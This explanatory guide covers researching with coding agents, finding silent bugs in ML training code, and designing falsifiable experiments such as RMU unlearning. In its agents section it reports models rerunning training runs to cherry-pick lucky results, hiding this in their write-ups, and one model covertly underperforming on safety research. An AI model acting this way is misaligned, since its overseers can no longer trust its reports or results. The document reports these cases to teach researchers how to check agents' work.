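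Deleting the first position doesn't always solve the problem. Libraries process several prompts together by padding the shorter ones with filler tokens. If the filler goes on the left, deleting position 0 removes a filler token and leaves the token that causes the problem. Running the prompts one at a time avoids this and takes seconds for 64 short prompts.

It is also easy to get layer numbers wrong. The Hugging Face library returns 13 sets of activations for a 12-layer model, because it includes the input to the first layer as entry 0. Entry 6 is then the output of the sixth layer, which has index 5 in Python. Someone who takes a steering vector from entry 6 and adds it to the output of the layer with index 6 adds it one layer too late. The steering may still work, but less well, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

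If the experiment works, the score rises with *α* until the text becomes incoherent. At high strengths, GPT-2 may just repeat one cheerful word, and the judge may still give that text the top score, so the researcher has to read the texts as well as the scores. The researcher also needs controls, such as a random vector of the same length, to show that the effect is specific to this vector.

### Two views of coding agents

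A current coding agent can do this whole exercise from a short description, so why should a mathematician learn to do it? In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have those systems write the tests too. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells such a system, but other evidence supports his account. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices.

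Nanda thinks AI tools help newcomers a great deal. In September 2025 he wrote that his MATS scholars of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed a good part of this to better language models. He had told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that the models were quite bad at expert work but pretty good at junior-level work, which lowers the barrier to entering a field. This is one mentor's impression of two groups, and the later group may have been stronger for other reasons. But the models have improved a lot since then, so the effect has probably grown.

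The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 were more worried. They said senior engineers got much more out of agents than junior ones, because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the agent's code as it was and built "spaghetti code" that somebody then had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to direct and check AI systems.

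These views can be reconciled. Nanda's scholars had passed a demanding research task to get in and had a mentor who could notice when a result looked wrong, so some checking was already in place when agents helped them produce code. A mathematician working alone with an agent gets the same help but has nobody to do the checking. So a lot depends on whether people can learn to check code that they never struggled to write.

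### What happens to the learner

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that ticks while other functions run, and retrieving records without crashing when some are missing. Half had an AI assistant in a side panel, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

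Keeping the control group from using AI was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of the group used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite a stricter warning. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap given in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The standardised difference was 0.74, but with 26 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance.

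The largest gap was on debugging questions, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison in advance. They think the gap arose because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to let an agent write the code and only check it, because checking code requires finding errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

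| What the AI users did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
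| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The 86% figure comes from two people. Still, those who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything, which suggests that people can learn without spending much more time.

The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, since users don't even have to think about how to phrase a question. They measured knowledge only minutes after the task, so nobody knows how the two groups would have compared after a month of practice. The participants were also not much like theorists. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding.

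Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Those with access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage when they had to work without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

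Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a practice record that looked more like AI use was associated with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users who had reached elite contests, perhaps because people who let AI replace their practice never get that far. The study is observational, but like the trials it suggests that asking an AI for explanations is fairly safe for a learner and that having it do the work is not.

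### How much faster experienced programmers get

A large gain in speed might justify a loss of skill. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought that AI had made them faster, and their estimates were off by 40 percentage points on average. This suggests that feeling productive is not a reliable sign that an agent is useful.

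The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially.

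People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. The difference between speed and value matters in research because an agent can build an interactive dashboard for a dataset in minutes even if the project doesn't need one.

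Newer evidence suggests that research has sped up at the companies that use agents most. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a later investigation at Anthropic, in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. At OpenAI, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Planning a research career around the slowdown of early 2025 would be foolish. But all these figures describe skilled people, most of them in teams that review each other's work, so a beginner can't assume the same gain.

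### Agents doing the research themselves

The ability to check agents' work would matter less if agents could reliably carry out whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The test compared their results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

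Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's method didn't help. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the human method did better but still fell short of it, so part of the difficulty was implementing the idea, not just coming up with it.

The write-ups are the most instructive part for someone learning to supervise agents. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like progress. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of eight identical runs will beat the typical run by about 1.4 points on average. The final script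 has nothing wrong with it, so a supervisor can't detect this by reading it and has to know how many runs there were.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions and had the original human authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the human authors rejected both results. The study is part of CRUX, a Princeton project. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), CRUX members wrote down their predictions before the runs. Two questions are a tiny sample, but they show that an agent can write working code without answering the research question well.

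In a much larger experiment, 936 agents produced 936 studies over 12 weeks, some of them on interpretability. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, the agents' work scored above human preprints for rigour and clarity in blind comparisons. But the agents overlooked errors in experimental code when they reviewed only a paper's text, and running the code and data exposed flaws that such reviews had missed. A well-written report from an agent is therefore weak evidence that the code behind it is correct.

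Agents may also do worse work than they are capable of. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

### A routine for working with agents

The routine below combines Nanda's advice with the evidence above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

**Writing the basics by hand once teaches a researcher what to check in an agent's code.** Nanda recommends that people learning a new library use a browser chatbot as a tutor and never paste in its code. The happiness exercise is a good place to do this. A researcher who has spent an afternoon on a problem with the first token will know to ask an agent how it handled that token.

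**Code that is tedious to write and quick to check is worth delegating to an AI agent.** Plots, file handling, caching, and turning a notebook into scripts all qualify, because mistakes in them tend to be visible or minor. Success rates vary a lot between tasks that sound similar. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A beginner can learn the rates for their own tasks by keeping a tally.

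Before an AI agent starts on an experiment, the researcher should write down the question, the measure of success, the expected array shapes and the number of runs. The agent should log every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and the researcher should compare the number of runs in the log with the number of output files. These steps make it much harder to mistake a lucky rerun for a discovery.

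**Any code that could change the conclusion is worth reading line by line.** This is usually a small part of the code. In the truth-probe project, it would be the lines that pair sentences with labels, separate training data from test data, choose the token position and compute the score. In the happiness exercise, it would be the averaging, the choice of layer and the instructions to the judge. It helps to ask the agent about any line you don't understand, then predict what would happen if you changed it and run the changed version to check your prediction. Finding bugs that cause no error takes further techniques, but they won't help much if nobody has read these lines.

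**Re-implementing the main result before publishing it can catch errors.** Nanda recommends doing this by hand if an AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment. The second version can leave out the plots, the caching and everything else that made the first one long, so the happiness vector takes perhaps 20 lines. The researcher writes these without looking at the agent's code and compares intermediate results as well as final scores, because two wrong programs can both produce a rising curve. On the same prompts, the two lists of 768 numbers should agree to several decimal places. A second agent working only from a written description is an easier substitute, but it may make the same mistake as the first, especially if both run on the same model.

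## Finding bugs in training code that runs without errors

A silent bug is an error that lets code run to the end and give plausible but wrong results. Training code is prone to silent bugs because training can still lower the loss when part of the code is wrong. If a mistake stops half of a network's layers from learning, the other half still adapts and the loss still falls, though not as far. The researcher sees a normal-looking loss curve and a slightly disappointing model, but no error message that would help locate the bug.

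*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) describes a bug that a network can learn to compensate for. A programmer adds mirror images to a set of training pictures but forgets to swap "left" and "right" in the mirror images' labels. The network can still work pretty well because it can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them.

Silent bugs also mislead people about the cause of a bad result. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous ones unless the program clears them, and forgetting to clear them makes training erratic. *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs* (Hong, Sun and colleagues) points out that a programmer with this bug might clean up the dataset, see better results, and conclude that the data had caused the problem.

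A patient reader can in principle find the invalid step in a proof of a false statement, because everything the argument depends on is on the page. A training script depends on much that isn't on the page, including the data, the array shapes at run time, and the versions of a dozen libraries. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. The system found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. A coding agent noticed at most four of the 61 by reading code while it set up the checks. The rest were found by running code and comparing the results.

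One bug that the agent did find by reading was in the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The code transposed some of the model's weight matrices, but they were square, so every shape check passed. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still went down.

In another case, the code implemented the formula correctly, but rounding erased small weight updates. The program stored its weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding an update of 0.000005 gives back the same number. Wen and colleagues sampled the weights and found that 92% of those a training step should have changed kept their old values, while the loss looked normal.

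### The checks, in order

The procedure below mostly follows Karpathy's recipe, with details added for language models. It starts with the parts that everything else depends on.

It helps to look at the data before writing any model code. Karpathy spends hours scanning thousands of examples, and has found duplicates, corrupted images and wrong labels this way. The arrays should also be checked immediately before they enter the model, since loading, shuffling and cropping can damage them. For a language model, this means turning the token numbers back into text and printing it beside the labels. In the truth-probe project, printing 20 examples this way would be enough to expose shuffled labels, because about half the labels would be visibly wrong.

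Then check the loss before any training. An untrained classifier should have no preference among *n* classes, so it gives each a probability of about 1/*n*. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so it should start near −ln(1/*n*) = ln *n*. This is 0.693 for two classes and 10.82 for GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The check takes seconds, and the wrong value often suggests the mistake:

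| What the code does | Two classes | GPT-2's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the loss correctly | 0.693 | 10.82 |
| Uses logarithms to base 2 | 1.000 | 15.62 |
| Adds up 32 items instead of averaging them | 22.18 | 346.4 |
| Counts padding as zero loss, when half the batch is padding | 0.347 | 5.41 |

A high starting loss can also come from initial weights that are too large, which make the model's predictions confident before it has learned anything. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found that two families of standard image models started at two to six times ln *n* on ten classes because of their default settings. For an already trained model, the right comparison is the original model's loss. The wrongly loaded gpt-oss-20b had a loss of 17.08, worse than the roughly 12.2 it would have scored by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

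The next check is to train on a single small batch, perhaps two examples, until the loss reaches its minimum, usually zero. A network with enough parameters can memorise two examples, so if this one fails to, something is wrong with the loss, the gradients or the optimiser (the part of the program that updates the parameters), and there is no point in training on the full dataset yet.

Overfitting one batch is probably the most popular debugging advice in machine learning. Gwardys tried it and several other tests on 103 standard models planted with 17 kinds of silent bug. Overfitting one batch caught 24% of the bugs, and 22% in a further 191 models. It caught 89% of the cases where the learning rate was zero, but none where the program never used one of the layers or ignored the attention mask, because the loss still falls with either mistake. But a model passed Gwardys's version of the test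 if its loss fell by 10% within 100 steps. Karpathy's version is much stricter, since it requires the lowest achievable loss, and would probably catch more.

The next check is to compare the model with a trivial baseline. Karpathy sets every input to zero, trains again, and checks that the result is worse than with the real inputs. If it isn't, the model has learned nothing from them. Another useful baseline is the best constant guess. If 10% of the examples are positive, a program that always predicts a 10% probability gets a cross-entropy loss of 0.325, and an accuracy of 90% if it has to choose a class. Both numbers look respectable next to the 0.693 loss from always predicting 50% and the 50% accuracy from guessing at random.

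Karpathy adds the interesting parts only at this stage, one at a time. He predicts how much each should help and investigates if it doesn't. If a researcher adds ten components at once and gets a bad result, the cause could be any of the ten or a bad interaction between any of the 45 pairs. The same approach works within a single function. Karpathy almost always writes a slow version with explicit loops first, then replaces the loops one by one with array operations and checks that the output stays the same.

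If the random seed is fixed during debugging, a change in the results most likely comes from a change to the code. But a fixed seed doesn't always make runs identical. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which runs with the same setup and fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. Once everything seems to work, it helps to vary the seed, because a result that appears with only one seed may be due to luck.

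The last check is to reproduce a published score with a standard model on a standard dataset. A score well above the published one is as suspicious as one well below it. This check comes last because a wrong score is very little help in locating the mistake, but it tests the whole program at once, including parts that nobody thought to check, against a result from someone else's code.

### A loss that ignores which answer belongs to which question

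Suppose a model predicts one number for each of four inputs. The correct answers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model gets all four right. The loss is the average squared difference, so it should be 0.

The predictions come out of the last layer with shape (4, 1), a column, while the targets have shape (4), a plain list. When the program subtracts one from the other, broadcasting stretches both to 4 × 4, so it computes 16 differences instead of four. Their squares are:

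| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Prediction 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prediction 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

They add up to 40, so the average is 2.5. Only the diagonal should have counted.

What happens in training is worse. For predictions *pᵢ* and targets *tⱼ*, where *t̄* is the average target, the loss that the program computes is

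mean of (*pᵢ* − *tⱼ*)² over all *i* and *j* = variance of the targets + mean of (*pᵢ* − *t̄*)² over *i*

The first term is constant, 1.25 in this case. The second is smallest when every prediction equals the average target, 2.5. Training therefore moves a perfect model, whose loss is coincidentally also 2.5, towards one that predicts 2.5 for every input and has a loss of 1.25. More data or compute won't help, because the loss no longer depends on which target belongs to which input.

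The loss curve looks healthy. The loss falls by 83%, from 7.5 when the model predicts 0 everywhere to 1.25. That easily passes a test that requires a 10% drop, but it fails Karpathy's test because the loss never gets near zero. Training with all inputs set to zero would also expose the bug, since the model would do equally well. The quickest test is to shuffle the targets while keeping the predictions fixed, which should change the loss but doesn't here.

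PyTorch's built-in function for squared error prints a warning when the predictions and targets have different shapes. The same formula written by hand gives no warning, and neither do most home-made accuracy calculations. Gwardys lists an accuracy computed on broadcast shapes among the bugs that users had brought to Stack Overflow. A shape check just before the subtraction prevents these bugs.

### A language model that can read ahead

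The other example makes results look too good. A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once. To predict the word after "The city of Paris is in", it may use those six words but not the next word, "France". Since "France" is in the same array, the model needs a causal mask to hide it. Each attention layer lets a position gather information from other positions. The mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, and the next step turns those scores into weights of exactly zero.

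If the mask is missing, the position that has to predict "France" can copy it from the input. The model soon learns to do this at every position, and the loss falls towards zero. An off-by-one mask that lets each position use one later token has the same effect, because that token is the one the position has to predict.

Researchers who know what losses are plausible can spot some bugs from the loss alone. GPT-2 Small has a loss of a little over 3 on ordinary web text, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e⁻³, or 5%. A loss of 0.05 would mean a probability of about 95%, and English isn't that predictable. Someone who has never trained a language model may mistake such a low loss for a good result.

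Most of the checks above miss this bug. The untrained model's loss still starts at 10.82, and the model overfits a single batch even faster than usual and beats every trivial baseline. Testing on held-out text doesn't help, because the model can copy the next token there too. Comparing the result with a published score does reveal the problem. So does generating text, because the model then has no next token to copy and produces nonsense.

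You can also test this directly by running the model on "The city of Paris is in France", then again with "France" replaced by "Italy". The outputs at the first six words must be the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. Physicists will recognise this as a causality condition, since a later change must not affect an earlier response. Karpathy's equivalent test computes the gradient of the output at one position with respect to every input and checks that it is zero for later inputs. The same method finds code that mixes information between examples in a batch.

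A related mistake is to misalign the targets while the mask is correct. The target at each position should be the next token, so the targets are the inputs shifted by one. If the programmer forgets the shift, the model learns to repeat the current token and the loss again goes to nearly zero. Some libraries, including Hugging Face's, shift the targets themselves. A programmer who also shifts them trains the model to predict two tokens ahead, and the loss falls normally but stays too high. The "Italy" test passes in both cases. Printing each input token next to the target the loss actually uses at that position shows the problem immediately.

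### Chat templates and tokens

Many interpretability and evaluation researchers never train a language model, but silent bugs affect them too. Developers train assistant models on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends. A program that omits the template, or uses another model's, still gets fluent text back. The researcher is then testing the model on input in an unfamiliar format, and may wrongly conclude that it lacks a skill or a safety behavior.

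Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 12 concerned templates, tokens or which tokens count towards the loss, and 11 of those were silent. In one case, the training code for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model didn't learn to stop. These counts come from training runs. Similar mistakes are easy to make in evaluations, but it is unknown how often they distort published ones.

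Some multiple-choice tests end each prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D. In many vocabularies, "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens, and after a colon the model puts nearly all its probability on the versions with the space. A program that looks up the versions without the space compares four tiny probabilities, which may still be loosely related to how the model ranks the answers. The score might then be 45% when it should be 70%. Because guessing would give 25%, a score of 45% looks like the result of a mediocre model, so a researcher is unlikely to look for a bug.

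Interpretability results also depend on which token's activations the code reads. The truth probes use the activations at the sentence's final full stop. If a researcher later wraps the sentences in a chat template but keeps the line of code that takes the last position, the program will read the activations at one of the template's markers instead. The probe may still score well, because those activations can also contain information from the whole sentence, but any comparison with the earlier results is wrong. Printing every token with its position number, and marking the chosen one, takes a minute and exposes the mistake. It also shows whether the beginning-of-text marker appears twice, which often happens when the template and the tokeniser each add one.

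Other inputs in the same batch can also affect a result. Gwardys found that the outputs of GCViT, a published image model, changed by up to 0.01 depending on which images it processed together, compared with an average output magnitude of 0.21. Three language models in Hugging Face's library ignored the mask that hides padding, so the amount of padding altered their predictions. Researchers can test for this by running one input alone and again in a batch with longer ones, then comparing the outputs. Running it twice in exactly the same way is also worthwhile. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced a bug that left dropout on during evaluation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so leaving it on made the evaluation results different each time.

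Researchers who run open models at scale usually rely on a serving engine, a program that generates text quickly for many requests. *Ekka* (2026) collects 90 silent errors that users reported in two popular engines, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. An evaluation can therefore be wrong even if the researcher's own code is correct. A reasonable precaution before a large run is to put a few dozen prompts through a slower reference implementation as well and compare the probabilities.

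### Eight months instead of three

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) is the best-known account of how long debugging can take. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using rewards. As a side project, Rahtz set out to reproduce a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind in which the rewards came from human feedback. Rahtz's estimate of about three months was meant to be pessimistic, but the project took about eight, partly because of interruptions. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

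Rahtz lost a couple of months to one bug. The program used its observations in two places, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them (put them on a standard scale) in one of the two. The accuracy of the part that received the raw data looked fine. But feeding in the differences between successive video frames helped far more than it should have, and Rahtz investigated why instead of just accepting the gain. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the constant background, which suggested that the problem was the scale of the data.

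Near the end, Rahtz couldn't get even the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, to train reliably. When he repeated a run that had once worked, one of three new attempts succeeded.

Rahtz compares being stuck on such a bug to being stuck on a mathematics problem. Ordinary programming bugs usually leave clues that lead to a fix within a couple of days. These bugs often left none, so Rahtz could only keep trying things and watch for small details that didn't fit. When runs took ten hours, Rahtz made faster progress by spending up to an hour before each one listing possible causes, and by keeping a detailed log of what had been ruled out. This part of debugging may suit theorists, who have had plenty of practice at this kind of patience, though Rahtz doesn't compare people with different training.

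The figures are too old to use for planning a project today. Reinforcement learning was unusually unreliable in 2018, the libraries were worse, and a coding agent can now do much of the work, though it adds bugs of its own. Rahtz had also aimed to improve at research, but noticeably improved only at engineering.

### Which bugs are common

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, examined 1,059 items from Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They ended up with 375 faults of 92 types, some silent and some not. The most common ones in the two kinds of source were quite different:

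| Fault | Stack Overflow and GitHub | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Missing preprocessing of data | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong array shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong shape of input to a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Wrong use of a library function | 10 | 0 |

People ask online about problems they can paste into a question, such as shape errors, but developers who were interviewed talked about problems with data. A follow-up survey of 21 other developers suggests a reason for the difference. Of those who had encountered problems with training data, 78% said these took a lot of effort to find and fix, while 71% of those who had encountered wrong array shapes said these took little. Some wrong shapes also raise no error. One interviewee had loaded images with their dimensions in the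 wrong order and said of the program, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

Hong and colleagues studied only silent bugs, extracting 365 from 14,523 posts on the PyTorch forum. In 116, the loss or accuracy behaved strangely during training, for example by not changing at all. In 82, the loss or accuracy had an implausible value, and in 59 the model's outputs were wrong, such as the same label for every input. The cause was in the training and execution code in 196 cases (54%).

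Silent errors can come from outside the user's code. Jiang and colleagues traced 88 silent errors to their causes and found 32% in user code, 32% in the training framework, and most of the rest in mathematical libraries, hardware and compilers. They took 70 of the 88 from GitHub issues, many of them about the libraries themselves, so libraries probably cause a smaller share of the errors in a small project. An earlier study, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), examined 1,168 Keras and TensorFlow issues and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. It makes sense for a newcomer with a strange result to suspect their own code first, and the library only when a very short program shows the same behaviour.

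Many silent bugs in the user's code are outside the model. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow and found nine silent ones, six of which had nothing to do with the network's design. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately. In another, it never reset a running total of the loss. A theorist who rechecks the architecture and its equations after every disappointing result will be looking in the wrong place for bugs like these.

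All of these collections miss bugs that nobody noticed. They also don't record what the programmers had studied, but Hong and colleagues report that people with more than a year of experience still ask about simple silent bugs, so these bugs don't only affect beginners.

### How well tools find them

Watching the loss and accuracy is a poor way to find these bugs. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and automatic monitors of these numbers detected only two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. One of the 20 had affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Some of its layers were copied across several GPUs, and a bug made the copies diverge. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers didn't notice the problem for ten days.

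Tools that run more specific tests do much better. Jiang and colleagues built one that works out rules, such as "these copies should stay identical", from programs known to be good, then checks whether new runs follow them. Gwardys's tool runs 18 checks on one batch, usually in about a second. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool for finding silent bugs in training spread over many GPUs. Hong and colleagues wrote one that searches source code for common patterns of mistakes.

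| Tool | Tested on | Found | A simpler method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 20 real errors | 18 | 2 (monitoring loss and accuracy) |
| Gwardys | 2,561 planted bugs in 191 models | 78% | 22% (overfitting one batch) |
| *TTrace* | 11 real bugs in distributed training | 11 | not given |
| Hong and colleagues | Code from forum posts | 85% | 52% (ChatGPT at the time) |

The rows aren't comparable, and the developers of each tool ran the tests. Gwardys reports that of 18 real errors published by Jiang and colleagues, only three were the kind that checks on a model can detect. The figure for ChatGPT is also out of date, as it describes a much weaker system than current ones.

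Recent tools use AI agents to diagnose problems as well as detect them. *Ekka* reports diagnosing 17 known errors in serving engines for about $30 each, with accuracy 24% to 34% better than earlier systems. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the engines' developers confirmed. At Amazon, an agent traced all 61 problems to a cause and found the responsible code for 50 of them. In one case, a run on eight machines had run out of memory and crashed. The agent reproduced the crash on one machine in about three minutes and, by reading the code, found an operation whose memory use grew much faster than the length of the text. It then derived a formula that exactly matched all 16 memory requests in the logs.

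Wen and colleagues let the agent choose which checks to run, but the rules for passing are fixed in advance. Every check compares the training code with something that code didn't produce, such as the model's official release or a separate calculation at higher precision. These comparisons first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it.

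These tools are for training and serving models. A new probe or steering vector has no official version to compare with, so the researcher has to construct a case with a known answer. For the truth probe, the researcher could add a fixed direction to half of a set of random activations, label that half "true", and run the whole program on the result. The probe should recover the direction almost exactly. With shuffled labels, its score on held-out examples should drop to about 0.5. Neither test involves a language model, so if either fails, the bug is in the code.

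## Designing experiments that could prove you wrong

An experiment tests a belief only if some realistic outcome would count against it. Otherwise, even code that passes every check for bugs can lead to a false conclusion. Beginners often run experiments to illustrate something they already believe. For example, someone who thinks a vector represents happiness adds it to a model, gets more cheerful text, and counts that as confirmation without asking what else could have made the text cheerful.

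### An unlearning method that worked for another reason

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety and collaborators, introduces a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with an unlearning method called CUT. CUT lowered models' scores on this test to about chance and hardly changed their scores on a general-knowledge test.

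CUT trained a model to shift its activations on hazardous text in a "novice-like" direction, and the results were just what this idea predicts. But the training also made the activations much larger, and later layers might struggle to process such large inputs whatever their direction. The two explanations agree about some experiments and disagree about others:

| Change to the activations | Test score if direction matters | Test score if size matters |
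|---|---|---|
| Large push in the novice direction (CUT) | Falls | Falls |
| Equally large push in a random direction | Stays high | Falls |
| Small push in the novice direction | Falls | Stays high |

The random push would help to decide between them, but repeating the experiment in the top row on ten more models would not. The team eventually tried the random push in further ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. An appendix to the revised paper, also called *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), reports that a random vector of the same length worked as well as the novice direction. The team adopted this simpler version and named it RMU. On Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing gives 25%) and the general-knowledge score only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

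According to the appendix, RMU's inventors discovered for themselves that the vector in their earlier method wasn't meaningful, and RMU is the corrected method. A popular version of the story instead says that RMU used the supposedly meaningful vector and that others debunked it in follow-up work. The appendix gives no side-by-side scores for the two methods, and scores published at different times can't be safely compared because the test shrank from 4,157 questions to 3,668 in between.

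Later work mostly supports the size explanation. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) concludes that RMU works when the target vector is longer than the model's own activations on the hazardous text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) suggests an additional mechanism. RMU pushes the activations of every hazardous token towards the same point, and the closer they get to it, the less they can depend on which token comes next. Pushing the activations towards the same *short* vector would help separate the two mechanisms, since it removes the differences between tokens without making the activations large.

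The random control showed that forgetting doesn't need a meaningful direction, but the direction can still affect other behavior. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truth, the models still lost the hazardous knowledge and also scored higher on a test of truthfulness.

### From a belief to a test

The claim that RMU removes hazardous knowledge is a good one to practise on, because it could fail in several ways. The procedure has four steps:

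1. **State the claim so that it could be wrong.** "RMU removes knowledge" is too vague. "After RMU, no method cheaper than teaching the subject again will raise the model's score much above chance" is something a critic can attack.
2. **List ways it could be false.** Nanda recommends setting a timer for five minutes and brainstorming. The model may know the answers but refuse to give them. The knowledge may be present in the activations without reaching the output. An unusual prompt or a little more training may bring it back. Or RMU may have damaged the model generally, so that it does worse on everything.
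3. **Choose the experiment whose outcome differs most between the explanations.** How quickly it runs also matters, but an experiment that every explanation passes teaches nothing at any speed.
4. **Write down a prediction before running it.** The note should contain a number and say which result would make you give up the claim.

Step 3 has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a result has a 90% probability if the claim is true and an 80% probability if a rival explanation is true. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the probability under the rival is only 10%, the odds go up by a factor of nine. It would take about 19 independent experiments of the first kind to match one of the second.

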